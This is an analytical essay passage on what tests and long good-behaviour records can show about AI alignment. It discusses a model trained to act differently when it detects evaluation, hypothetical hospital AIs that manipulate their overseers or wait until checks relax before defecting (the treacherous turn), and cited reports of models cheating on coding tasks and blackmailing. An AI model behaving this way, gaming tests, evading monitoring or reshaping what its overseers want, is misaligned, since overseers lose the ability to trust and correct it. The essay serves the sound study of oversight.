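Most of the conclusion is built into the assumptions. If two AIs behave the same in every case anyone observes, observation can't tell them apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, however large. Santos-Grueiro concedes that the existence of hypotheses that agree on every test but differ elsewhere "follows directly from the finite support" of the tests. The proof doesn't require evaluation awareness, because an AI that ignored every sign of a test could still behave differently in cases nobody tested.

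Evaluation awareness undermines the usual way of generalizing from finite data. A tester who draws 1,000 cases at random from an AI's ordinary work and finds no failures can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The estimate covers cases she hasn't seen because she sampled at random. But if the AI can tell which cases are in the sample and treats them differently, her inference fails, and a larger sample of the same kind won't help.

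Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently such an AI can behave in tests and in ordinary use. The limit depends on the mutual information *I* between what the AI observes and whether it is being tested, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*).

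If the AI's observations contain no information about whether it is being tested, *I* is 0 and the AI must act the same way in tests and afterwards. A perfect signal of testing would give an *I* of about 0.69. If *I* is only 0.02, the probability of any action can differ by at most 0.2 between the two settings. This limit is still fairly loose, because an AI that never took an action in tests could take it in one case in twenty afterwards, which would be alarming if the action were switching off ventilators.

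This is more useful to a tester than the theorem because she can act on it. The closer her tests are to the AI's ordinary work, the less opportunity the AI has to behave differently in them.

### A small model that switches on cue

To show that a real language model can behave like this, Santos-Grueiro trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 1,500 examples. The same user requests appeared with two opening instructions, one identifying the setting as evaluation and the other as deployment. The model had to print a refusal label after the first and a compliance label after the second, so the experiment involved no harmful answers. On new requests with the original opening instructions, it chose the right label every time.

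Santos-Grueiro then reworded the opening instructions without changing their meaning. In 2,880 cases, half describing an evaluation and half describing deployment, the model printed the right label only 459 times, or 15.9%. It printed no valid label in two thirds of the cases. In the rest, it refused 458 times when the instructions described an evaluation and 501 times when they described deployment, and it complied once. The model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to the general idea of being tested.

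The experiment shows that a small model can easily learn to behave differently on cue. Santos-Grueiro uses this to answer the objection that training favours simple solutions and would therefore rarely produce such a switch. But he directly trained the model to switch, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

The switch wasn't well hidden either, since a tester who tried a few wordings would have noticed the model failing to print labels. Santos-Grueiro takes the fall from 100% to 15.9% as further evidence that evaluations reveal little about a model's underlying policy. But about four fifths of the errors were failures to print a valid label, which looks more like confusion than a hidden policy.

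### Why conduct doesn't fix a goal

More testing wouldn't remove every ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation can't work out what the person wants without making further assumptions. They had in mind AIs that learn human preferences, but the argument also applies to people trying to infer an AI's goals.

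Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, scores its actions, and a planner, *p*, turns the reward function into conduct. An observer sees only the combined result, *p*(R). Suppose a hospital AI always does what is best for its patients. We could describe it in two ways:

- It wants patients to be well, and it always chooses the best way to get what it wants.
- It wants patients to be ill, and it always chooses the worst way to get what it wants.

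Both descriptions predict the same behavior in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behavior.

The AI that wants patients to be ill can't be rejected as needlessly complicated, at least by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to that length, roughly two minus signs. Among the simplest descriptions are an agent that has no goals and acts as it does anyway, and an agent whose only goal is to do whatever it does.

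Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic description of a person would probably be longer, because it has to include her biases. For example, it would need to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper's results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some assumptions about what agents want and how rational they are, and that observation alone can't supply them.

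They also give a less far-fetched example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks he is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has persuaded her that he has them. We might find out by watching her play when she knows his hand, or by examining the steps of her reasoning, if we knew what each step meant.

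An AI that wants patients to be ill but always plans badly is harmless until somebody improves its planning. Its developers would not expect the harm that followed. Developers usually know more about how their AI plans than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows about how a person plans, so they can reject some strange goals. But to do so, they rely on something besides the AI's behavior.

### Misunderstanding and deception

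When an AI has the wrong goal, its overseers may also want to know whether it misunderstood them or is deceiving them. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) compares two AI gardeners whose owners both want native plants in a natural arrangement. Alpha has come to think beauty means symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and enthusiastically explains why. Beta understands its owner's taste but would rather grow grass, which is easier to maintain. It puts in native flowers when the owner visits and goes back to grass afterwards.

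Young describes both cases using mutual information. H is the goal the human intended, A is the AI's actual goal, B is its behaviour, and O is 1 if someone is observing it and 0 if not. Alpha's problem is goal drift, in which A tells us little about H. Its behaviour reflects its own goal whether or not anyone is watching. Beta's problem is deceptive alignment, in which its behaviour reveals much less about its goal when someone is watching:

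I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0).

Young adds that the behaviour people observe may be about equally likely in both cases. Young's discussion of chatbots that agree with users' mistaken opinions illustrates this better than the gardens do. The user sees the same answer whether the chatbot has acquired the goal of pleasing people or knows the opinion is mistaken and agrees only because it expects a good rating. A visit to the gardens, by contrast, would show one owner tulips in hexagons and the other exactly what he asked for.

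Young acknowledges that we can't measure goals directly, so these definitions are more useful for describing a problem than for detecting one. They also fit the self-interested manipulator badly. The manipulator puts waiting times on the first page whether or not anyone is checking, so its behaviour isn't deceptive by Young's definition. In year two it would count as goal drift, although it understands perfectly well what the board wants.

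By year ten, the manipulator would count as aligned. Young expects an ideally aligned AI to have a goal that shares information with the human's, to behave in ways that reflect this goal, and not to act differently when observed. The manipulator could meet all three conditions once the board wants throughput. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether the AI adopted the board's goal or the board adopted the AI's.

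### When only the verdicts match

The agent in the lava simulation passes its tests because it acts like a safe agent during them. The self-interested manipulator, by contrast, acts differently from the honest servant even in front of the board. The manipulator and the servant are alike only in that the board votes every year to keep them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest servant would put readmissions on the first page of this year's report with probability 0.8, and the manipulator with probability 0.05. The board is certain to approve the report in either case, so a minister who hears only about the vote learns nothing about which AI is running the hospitals.

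Someone who opens the report and finds readmissions on the first page learns a lot more than from the vote, since this finding is sixteen times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other, is 16 for this finding and 1 for the vote.

The board has the report too, and the report is evidence for one of the two hypotheses, so strictly speaking they aren't equivalent for the board. But the members judge each report by their ideas of what a good report looks like and what hospitals are for, and they got many of those ideas from earlier reports.

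The manipulator could behave exactly the same way in tests and in ordinary work, and the board would approve of it in both. More realistic tests therefore won't solve this problem, which is different from gaming a test.

The board's votes don't even settle what the board wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can override a person's behaviour. Manipulative advertising is a mild example, in which a system gets people to buy a product and then concludes that they must like it. Several descriptions of the person fit what she does afterwards. In the case of the year-ten board, they would be:

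- The board now wants throughput and votes sensibly to get it.
- The AI has overridden the board's judgement, but by coincidence the board still votes for exactly what it now wants.
- The board still wants patients to recover, and the AI has led it to vote against its own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's wishes when it puts her in a situation where she acts badly by her own reward function. The manipulator would meet this definition if the board still wants patients to recover, but not if the board really does want throughput. We would have to decide what the board wants before applying the definition, and the board's voting record fits both answers.

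Other people may be able to tell the AIs apart when the board can't. A visitor from the first country could compare the two sets of reports. A board member who retired after the first year might ask what happened to aftercare, and a surgeon might notice the same patients returning with the same infections. They need only some relevant evidence and a judgement that the AI hasn't shaped, not access to the AI's inner workings.

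They may still have trouble persuading the board. If the surgeon complains about readmissions, the members can reply that they know the figures and no longer consider them very important. The AI may also write the bulletins the surgeon reads, in which case her judgement may not be independent either. None of these people would catch the schemer from its reports, because the reports are honest.

### Whether better instruments would settle it

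Philosophers of science use the word "underdetermination" for cases in which the evidence isn't enough, either temporarily or permanently, to decide what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Descartes' evil demon as an example, since all our experiences would be the same if a demon caused them and there were no rocks or trees. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives an example closer to real science. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in one direction, so we can't find out by observation which is true.

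The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that such examples have made people too pessimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that what we can observe changes as scientists develop new instruments and methods. The other assumptions scientists use to derive predictions also change. Two theories that are equivalent today may therefore make different testable predictions later.

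Scientists have several times had rival theories that the available evidence couldn't decide between. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* describes how astronomers tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Newton might have been right, with an unseen planet, Vulcan, pulling on Mercury, or Einstein might have been right, with no such planet. The evidence didn't settle the matter until 1919, when Arthur Eddington observed a solar eclipse and found that the sun shifted the apparent positions of stars by the angle Einstein had predicted.

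A hospital board might likewise have only reports to rely on now, but later gain its own inspectors or a way to examine the AI's internal workings.

Critics of Laudan and Leplin reply that a theory might always have some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes. As Tulodziecki explains, people can also save a defeated theory by changing the assumptions around it. For example, when an experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, supporters of the particle theory of light could have blamed the measuring equipment. But Tulodziecki warns that fitting the evidence doesn't make a theory a serious rival, since even the claim that NASA faked the moon landing can be adjusted to fit every photograph.

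If a board member knows only that the AI behaves well, suspecting it of successful manipulation is like believing a conspiracy theory, since he can explain every good report as a result of the manipulation. But Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support, for instance because one follows from a more general theory that we have other reasons to accept. If the developers rewarded the AI for winning the board's votes, he has a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on the reports. He would have less reason to suspect an AI whose training gave it no incentive to influence the board.

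A board also has a harder time improving its instruments than astronomers did. A better telescope had no effect on Mercury's orbit, but a manipulator may hear about new inspectors and start influencing them before their first visit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan because they knew that Mercury's orbit didn't match their predictions. A satisfied board sees no problem, so it has little reason to pay for inspectors, and it may well ask the AI whether they would be worth the money.

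## What a long record of good behaviour can show

A hospital board that has had ten good years with its AI will usually trust it more than it did at the beginning. It has some reason to, because certain kinds of bad AI would probably have been caught by then. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells the board how much more trust the record justifies. It is simplest with odds:

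new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

If the board thinks an AI is as likely to be aligned as not, the odds are 1 to 1. A finding that is four times as probable from an aligned AI as from one that isn't raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the finding is equally probable from both, the odds don't change, however often the board repeats it.

### Ten clean years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board starts with three hypotheses. It gives 50% to an aligned AI, which never defects; 30% to an impatient manipulator, which has a 20% chance each year of defecting in a way the board notices; and 20% to a patient manipulator, which never visibly defects.

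An aligned AI or a patient manipulator is certain to have a clean year, while an impatient manipulator has one with probability 0.8. The probability that an impatient manipulator has ten clean years in a row is therefore 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the record gives 0.5 for aligned, 0.032 for impatient and 0.2 for patient. These add up to 0.732, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities.

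| Clean years | Aligned | Impatient manipulator | Patient manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 5 | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| 10 | 68% | 4% | 27% |
| 20 | 71% | under 1% | 28% |
| 30 | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% |

The first ten years of good behaviour add 18 points to the probability of alignment, and the next twenty add only three. The odds of alignment to patient manipulation stay at 5 to 2 however long the record gets, so the probability of alignment can never rise above five sevenths, or about 71%. The record also makes patient manipulation more probable, because it rules out the impatient kind.

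The ceiling depends entirely on the starting odds. If the board had given 2% to the patient manipulator and 48% to the impatient one, the same record would have taken the probability of alignment towards 96%. Two board members can therefore agree about everything that happened in thirty years and still disagree about whether to trust the AI, because they have different views on how common patient manipulators are among AIs of this kind. They can't resolve that difference by looking at this AI's clean record.

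### When approval counts against the AI

The board might have been annoyed with the AI even without noticing any defection. If aligned AIs annoy their overseers more often than manipulators do, many years of satisfaction are evidence of manipulation.

Suppose an aligned AI satisfies its overseers in 95% of years and a manipulator in 99%. Each satisfied year has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes the odds of alignment. Over twenty satisfied years, the ratios multiply to about 0.44, so odds of 5 to 2 in favour of alignment would fall to about 1.1 to 1.

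A year in which the AI annoys the board has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.01, or 5. One such year and nineteen satisfied ones multiply the odds of alignment by about 2.3, so a record with one annoyed year is better evidence of alignment than twenty satisfied years.

The result depends on the manipulator satisfying the board reliably. If it did so in only 90% of years, twenty satisfactory years would multiply the odds of alignment by about 2.9. The board therefore needs to estimate how often an aligned AI ought to displease it, preferably before looking at the record. It could base the estimate on how often a frank human manager would have displeased it over the same period.

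A sensible board can dislike bad news and still approve of the AI that reported it, so bad news alone won't separate an aligned AI's record from a manipulator's. An aligned AI is more likely to annoy the board members when the news reflects badly on them, for example when women in labour are travelling for an hour because the members insisted on closing a ward. It will also sometimes ask tiresome questions where a manipulator would guess what the members want to hear. If the surgeons on the board want new theatres and the treasurer wants a surplus, an honest report may please neither. An aligned AI can also displease the board by making mistakes.

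None of this applies when the job is easy and the overseers are well informed and agree with each other. An AI that only sets rotas might please everybody for twenty years, and we could conclude very little from that record.

A manipulator that knew how the board reasoned could also arrange an occasional quarrel over something trivial, such as the colour of the car park signs. So it matters what the quarrels were about. A manipulator would have more reason to avoid volunteering that its own scheduling error had delayed forty operations.

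### The treacherous turn

The patient manipulator in the calculation never defects. A more familiar worry is that an AI will behave well for a long time and then stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and pursues its own goals directly.

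In a story Bostrom tells, driverless lorries crash and military drones kill innocent people, but smarter versions do so less often. People infer that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and for years the data support them. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better and better, so they let it out, with disastrous results. The earlier trend was real, but it came from AIs too weak to gain anything by turning against people.

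An AI can behave well for a long time and then stop without its goals changing. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* points out that an agent may do best by trading with others below a certain level of ability, and by taking what it wants above that level. It may also want to look friendly while its operators can still shut it down.

The AI may not be pretending at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do this is to give helpful answers, be charming and make money, so the sponsor is more pleased every year. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The sponsor's growing satisfaction was not evidence that the AI wouldn't turn to such methods, because it had been aiming at that satisfaction from the start.

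In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists say that suffering which looks pointless may serve some good that we can't understand, so it doesn't count against God's existence. Bostrom similarly says that behaviour which looks safe may serve a plan that we can't understand. Since an AI might also hide how clever it is, Danaher suggests that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson could already be waiting to act on such a plan. He thinks this reasoning would lead to a "paralysing suspicion" of every AI.

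According to Danaher, we could take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. It resembles David Hume's argument that we can't infer that the sun will rise tomorrow just because it always has, an argument we sensibly ignore in daily life. Or we could accept the argument and stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't decide between the two, but he doubts that mere possibilities should carry so much weight.

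In the board's calculation, a clean record is useful but limited evidence of alignment. Ten clean years raised the probability of alignment from 50% to 68%. Further clean years added little, because a successful manipulator would also have a clean record. The sun's record of rising is different because we have no reason to give a 20% probability to the hypothesis that the sun is trying to win our trust.

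Carlsmith's claim about tests is more limited than the one Danaher attributes to Bostrom. If an AI has unintended objectives and understands that passing a test would help it achieve them, it has an incentive to pass. If it is better at appearing safe than its testers are at seeing through it, good results may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Engineers seldom have this problem, because even a dangerous aeroplane doesn't try to look safer than it is.

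Carlsmith gives an example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating too quickly, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some passed. Selection produced this behaviour in programs far too simple to have a strategy.

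Carlsmith's argument, though, depends on the AI being good at hiding its bad objectives. An AI that hides them poorly will fail some tests, so passing is good evidence that an AI is not of that kind. Critics of the treacherous turn mostly argue that hiding bad objectives is harder, or less worthwhile, than it sounds.

### Whether patience pays

One reply is that an AI loses a lot by waiting. A schemer that wants throughput but runs good hospitals until it can take over gives up some of what it wants every year, and it may never get its chance. If there is a 5% chance each year that the board replaces it with a newer model, it has only about a 21% chance of lasting thirty years. Waiting that long is worthwhile only if what it could eventually seize is almost five times as valuable to it as what it could seize today.

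*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about agents that win back trust in order to abuse it again. These agents must first cooperate for a long time, so the plan may not succeed.

Bostrom partly anticipates the reply. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and trust the next system more.

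The reply also doesn't apply to the manipulator in the second country. That AI gets more throughput each year by changing what the board wants, so it isn't waiting for anything and gives up very little by being patient.

### Whether weaker versions would slip

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that an AI with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author turned this into a rival prediction, the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with undesirable values reveals them before it can deceive people about them.

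If that is right, the board should look at the AI's predecessors. Suppose the developers trained three earlier versions in the same way. Suppose also that each had a 40% chance of giving itself away if this training produces manipulators, and no chance if it produces aligned AIs. If none of the three slipped, the odds that the current AI is aligned rather than patient would be multiplied by about 4.6, rising from 5 to 2 to nearly 12 to 1. Thirty more clean years from the current AI could not raise them that far.

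This works only if people would have noticed the slips and hadn't trained them away. When developers punish every lie they see, the next version may lie less or may lie more carefully, and either would produce a cleaner record. It also depends on how long an AI has a reason to deceive people before it becomes good at it. People would have many chances to catch it if that period lasted several model generations, but almost none if it lasted an afternoon. Danaher quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might move swiftly to hide that it had thought of deception at all.

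Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect a long period in which AIs are like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. People could observe problems in such AIs and correct them. All three work at the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

They were replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who list bad behaviour by existing models in the online appendix to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4 had engaged in blackmail. Barnett and his co-authors answer that such behaviour is rare and rather human. The list supports the sordid stumble by showing that weaker AIs do reveal their bad tendencies, but it also shows that they had such tendencies.

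### What a varied record rules out

Barnett and his co-authors also appeal to the variety of the record. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that the training never covered, and in November 2025 they wrote that people rarely, if ever, caught one plotting to kill everyone. An AI might be concealing alien motives in all those conversations, just as a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't take that suspicion about a colleague seriously without specific evidence.

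A varied ten-year record of good behaviour can easily be worth more than a monotonous thirty-year one. An AI that has run one quiet hospital for thirty years might still cheat when its budget falls, when a new minister arrives or when an epidemic fills the wards. If it has behaved well through all of those, we can reject the hypotheses that it cheats in such situations.

But ordinary use, however varied, seldom includes an easy opportunity to gain great power. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If people have never come across such a cheque, we can infer little from their modest ambitions about what they would do with one. Similarly, millions of requests for recipes and computer code don't show what an AI would do if it could safely take control of a country.

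The number of conversations can also be misleading. If they all involve copies of one model, the copies can behave alike without conspiring. A patient manipulator would make the same decision in each conversation, so a million good conversations may reflect a single decision to behave well.

The example of the colleague's cookies is convincing mainly because we already know that very few people are poisoners, and we didn't learn this from the colleague's baking. Barnett et al. are right that the mere possibility of a secret motive proves nothing. But a successful manipulator leaves no specific evidence, so the lack of such evidence can't make manipulation implausible. The board has to base its starting odds on something else, such as what it knows about how the developers trained the AI.

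### Trust as reduced monitoring

So far we have assumed that the board watches as closely in year thirty as it did in year one. Few boards would, since checking takes time and money. Some researchers define trust as reduced monitoring. On that definition, we can measure trust by counting checks, without knowing what anybody feels.

Perret and colleagues study this with a game in which pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In one version, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gains by cheating, but both are worse off if both cheat. Finding out what the other player did costs a small amount. Players who earn little tend to copy players who earn more, so successful strategies spread. There are five of them:

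- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then check every round and copy the other player's last move.
- Trust-based cooperation: play tit-for-tat until the other player has built up a good enough record, then cooperate and check only occasionally. If a check finds a defection, go back to tit-for-tat for good.
- Trust-based defection: cooperate until the other player starts to trust, then defect every time.

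Perret and colleagues liken the last strategy to a scheming AI that behaves until its auditors relax. How much the strategy gains depends on how often the trusting player still checks. Suppose a game has fifty rounds and she begins to trust after three. By the model's formula, she suffers about four defections before discovering the first if she checks a quarter of the remaining rounds at random, and about 21 if she checks one in 25.

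In the model's Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based cooperation is nevertheless the most successful strategy when checking reduces a player's payoff moderately. Adding both trust-based strategies increases cooperation overall, even though one is designed to exploit the other. When checking reduces the payoff greatly, constant defection is the most common strategy.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the idea to people who use AI and the companies, or creators, that make it. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or keep checking and stop if it is unsafe. They can also check less after several safe rounds, or after several unsafe ones. Creators make either safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI, for which they may be punished. The model has three simple long-run outcomes:

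| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Creators make unsafe AI and nobody adopts it | Unsafe AI does its users more harm than good |
| Creators make unsafe AI and everybody adopts it | It still does users some good, and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Creators make safe AI and everybody adopts it | The punishment is larger than the cost of safety |

The middle outcome is closest to the case of the satisfied hospital board. Users get some benefit from the product and have no reason to give it up, although a safe product would be better for them.

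Bashir and colleagues then vary the cost of checking in a simulation where a safe product is worth 4 to its user and punishment alone is too small to make safety worthwhile for creators. When checking costs little, nearly all creators soon make safe AI, and the most common type of user keeps checking creators that behave well. When a check costs 0.5, the population cycles. While products are safe, users who never check do better because they avoid the cost, so they multiply. Creators then cut corners on safety, and vigilant users become common again. When a check costs 1, most users stop checking, creators exploit them, and eventually nobody adopts the product.

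In another version, simulated users and creators learn by trial and error. Because they keep experimenting, a few users still check even when most don't, and this is often enough to keep the creators honest. Similarly, a hospital board might get much of the benefit of vigilance from one member who keeps checking.

These models are simpler than the board's situation. The creators in the 2026 model never behave well just to win trust. In both models, a check always reveals whether the other side cooperated. But if the AI has shaped the standards the board applies, checking more often won't help.

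### How trust weakens the record

When the board checks less, it learns less from each clean year. Suppose the impatient manipulator still defects in 20% of years, but the board now looks closely in only one year in four and never finds out later what it missed. The board's chance of catching a defection falls to 5% a year. Ten clean years used to multiply the odds that the AI is aligned rather than an impatient manipulator by about 9.3. Now they multiply those odds by only about 1.7, roughly the same as two and a third clean years under close attention.

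A thirty-year record can contain much less than thirty years of evidence, because the minutes may read "no problems found" every year even if hardly anybody was checking in the later years.

The loss is worse with an AI that exploits trust. It behaves well in the early years because the board is watching, so the board can't use those years to tell it from an aligned AI. It misbehaves in the later years, when the board could learn something by checking but has stopped. Unannounced checks deal with this fairly well if the AI can't predict them and the board would recognise what it found.

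### The cost of distrusting a good AI

The board could instead check everything forever and treat every oddity as a warning. Perret and colleagues show how constant checking can backfire when players sometimes defect by accident. A tit-for-tat player notices the accident and retaliates, the other player retaliates in turn, and one mistake can ruin many rounds. A trusting player often misses the accident and keeps cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust increases cooperation most when about 2 to 3% of moves are mistakes.

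*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) discusses AI systems' distrust of people, rather than people's distrust of AI, in decisions about whom to trust with loans or welfare. One of its cases is an automated system in Indiana designed to cut fraud and waste in welfare. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to, and an email told them they had failed to cooperate. A missing signature could be enough for someone to lose benefits. Officials who already believed that many claimants were dishonest had little reason to question a system whose results matched that belief.

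A suspicious hospital board could make the same mistakes about an AI. If it is determined never to trust a manipulator, it will start relying on weak signs of manipulation, such as an unusually tidy report. Years of satisfaction are a weak sign too, and it would be foolish to dismiss an AI for being popular. Knowles and colleagues also note that people nobody trusts get fewer chances to show that they are trustworthy. Similarly, a board that only lets its AI order bandages won't learn whether the AI can be trusted with other work.

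How suspicious the board should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose it thinks only the aligned and patient hypotheses are left, with odds of 5 to 2 in favour of the aligned one, and it could go back to human managers. It should do so if keeping a manipulator would be more than two and a half times as bad as losing an aligned AI.

If the only alternative is a new AI from the same developers, the new one would be 50% likely to be aligned and 50% likely to be some kind of manipulator, as the old one was at the start. After ten clean years, the old one is 68% likely to be aligned. Its record is a good reason for the board to prefer it to an untested copy of the same design, but a much worse reason to dismiss the inspectors.

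## Studies of human approval as a measure of good AI behaviour

How suspicious a hospital board should be depends partly on how often ordinary training produces AIs that win approval without deserving it. The best evidence currently comes from chatbots. Some users rate their conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A single user can't retrain a chatbot or switch it off, but if developers train on these ratings, together they help shape the next version, much as the board's votes do.

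### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave somebody "situationally disempowered". On their definition, this happens to a person to the extent that:

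1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions are out of line with her values.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her real opinion. She could be happy with its help in all three cases.

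The definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything, so it covers more than most definitions of manipulation. It also leaves out some kinds of dependence, such as that of a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS. He has lost a skill, but he still knows where he is and goes where he wants.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which exists whether or not the doctor misuses it. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings that were checked were within one level of the human rating, though this is a fairly lenient test with only four levels.

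Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

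When users' beliefs were at risk, the AI usually agreed too readily rather than making something up. In a typical case, a user suspected that people were watching him and asked whether he was crazy. The AI confirmed his suspicion, and he came back with a larger conspiracy theory.

### How users rated these conversations

To find out whether people minded, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the share in all rated conversations. They also looked at conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened, for example because the user had acted on a false belief or said they regretted taking the AI's advice.

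| What the AI may have distorted | Thumbs-up rate where there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People therefore gave better ratings than usual to conversations that put their judgement at risk. They gave worse ratings when they had recognised the harm, which was common when an AI had led them to act against their values. Those who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, and they remained pleased with the AI. They were in much the same position as the hospital board in year two, which approves of its AI because it wrongly thinks discharged patients are doing fine.

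The comparison is limited because only some users rate their conversations, and they rate the whole conversation rather than a particular answer. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. People might also give higher ratings to a conversation about a divorce than to one about a broken spreadsheet, whatever the AI says. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely. They also suggest that some people may want to defer to somebody else.

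Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data over the year, especially from about June 2025. New models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the ratings. The study's data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

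### Whether training passes the preference on

When training an AI, developers often use the scores of a preference model as the reward, rather than users' ratings directly. A preference model is a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models would favour disempowering answers.

They had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among its choices should have risen with sample size if the preference model favoured them, and fallen if it disfavoured them.

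The share hardly changed. This is more reassuring than the users' ratings, since the preference model did not strongly favour disempowering answers, but it did not discourage them either. Developers had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a model trained only on what users like might do worse. The program that classified the answers was also unreliable, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

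### What regret reveals

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually acted against their own values in roughly 270 of the December conversations (0.018%). Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Regret like this is useful evidence because it comes from the person who approved. If she says that the message didn't express what she meant, her earlier approval was unsound by her own standards, whereas an outsider who calls her preferences distorted has to defend some view of what she ought to want.

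She might also regret a message that said exactly what she meant, because her partner left her after reading it. The message would then be unwise or unlucky, but her regret wouldn't show that the AI had distorted her meaning. A complaint about the message itself is therefore better evidence of distortion than a complaint about what happened next. Many users in the study seem to have had both complaints.

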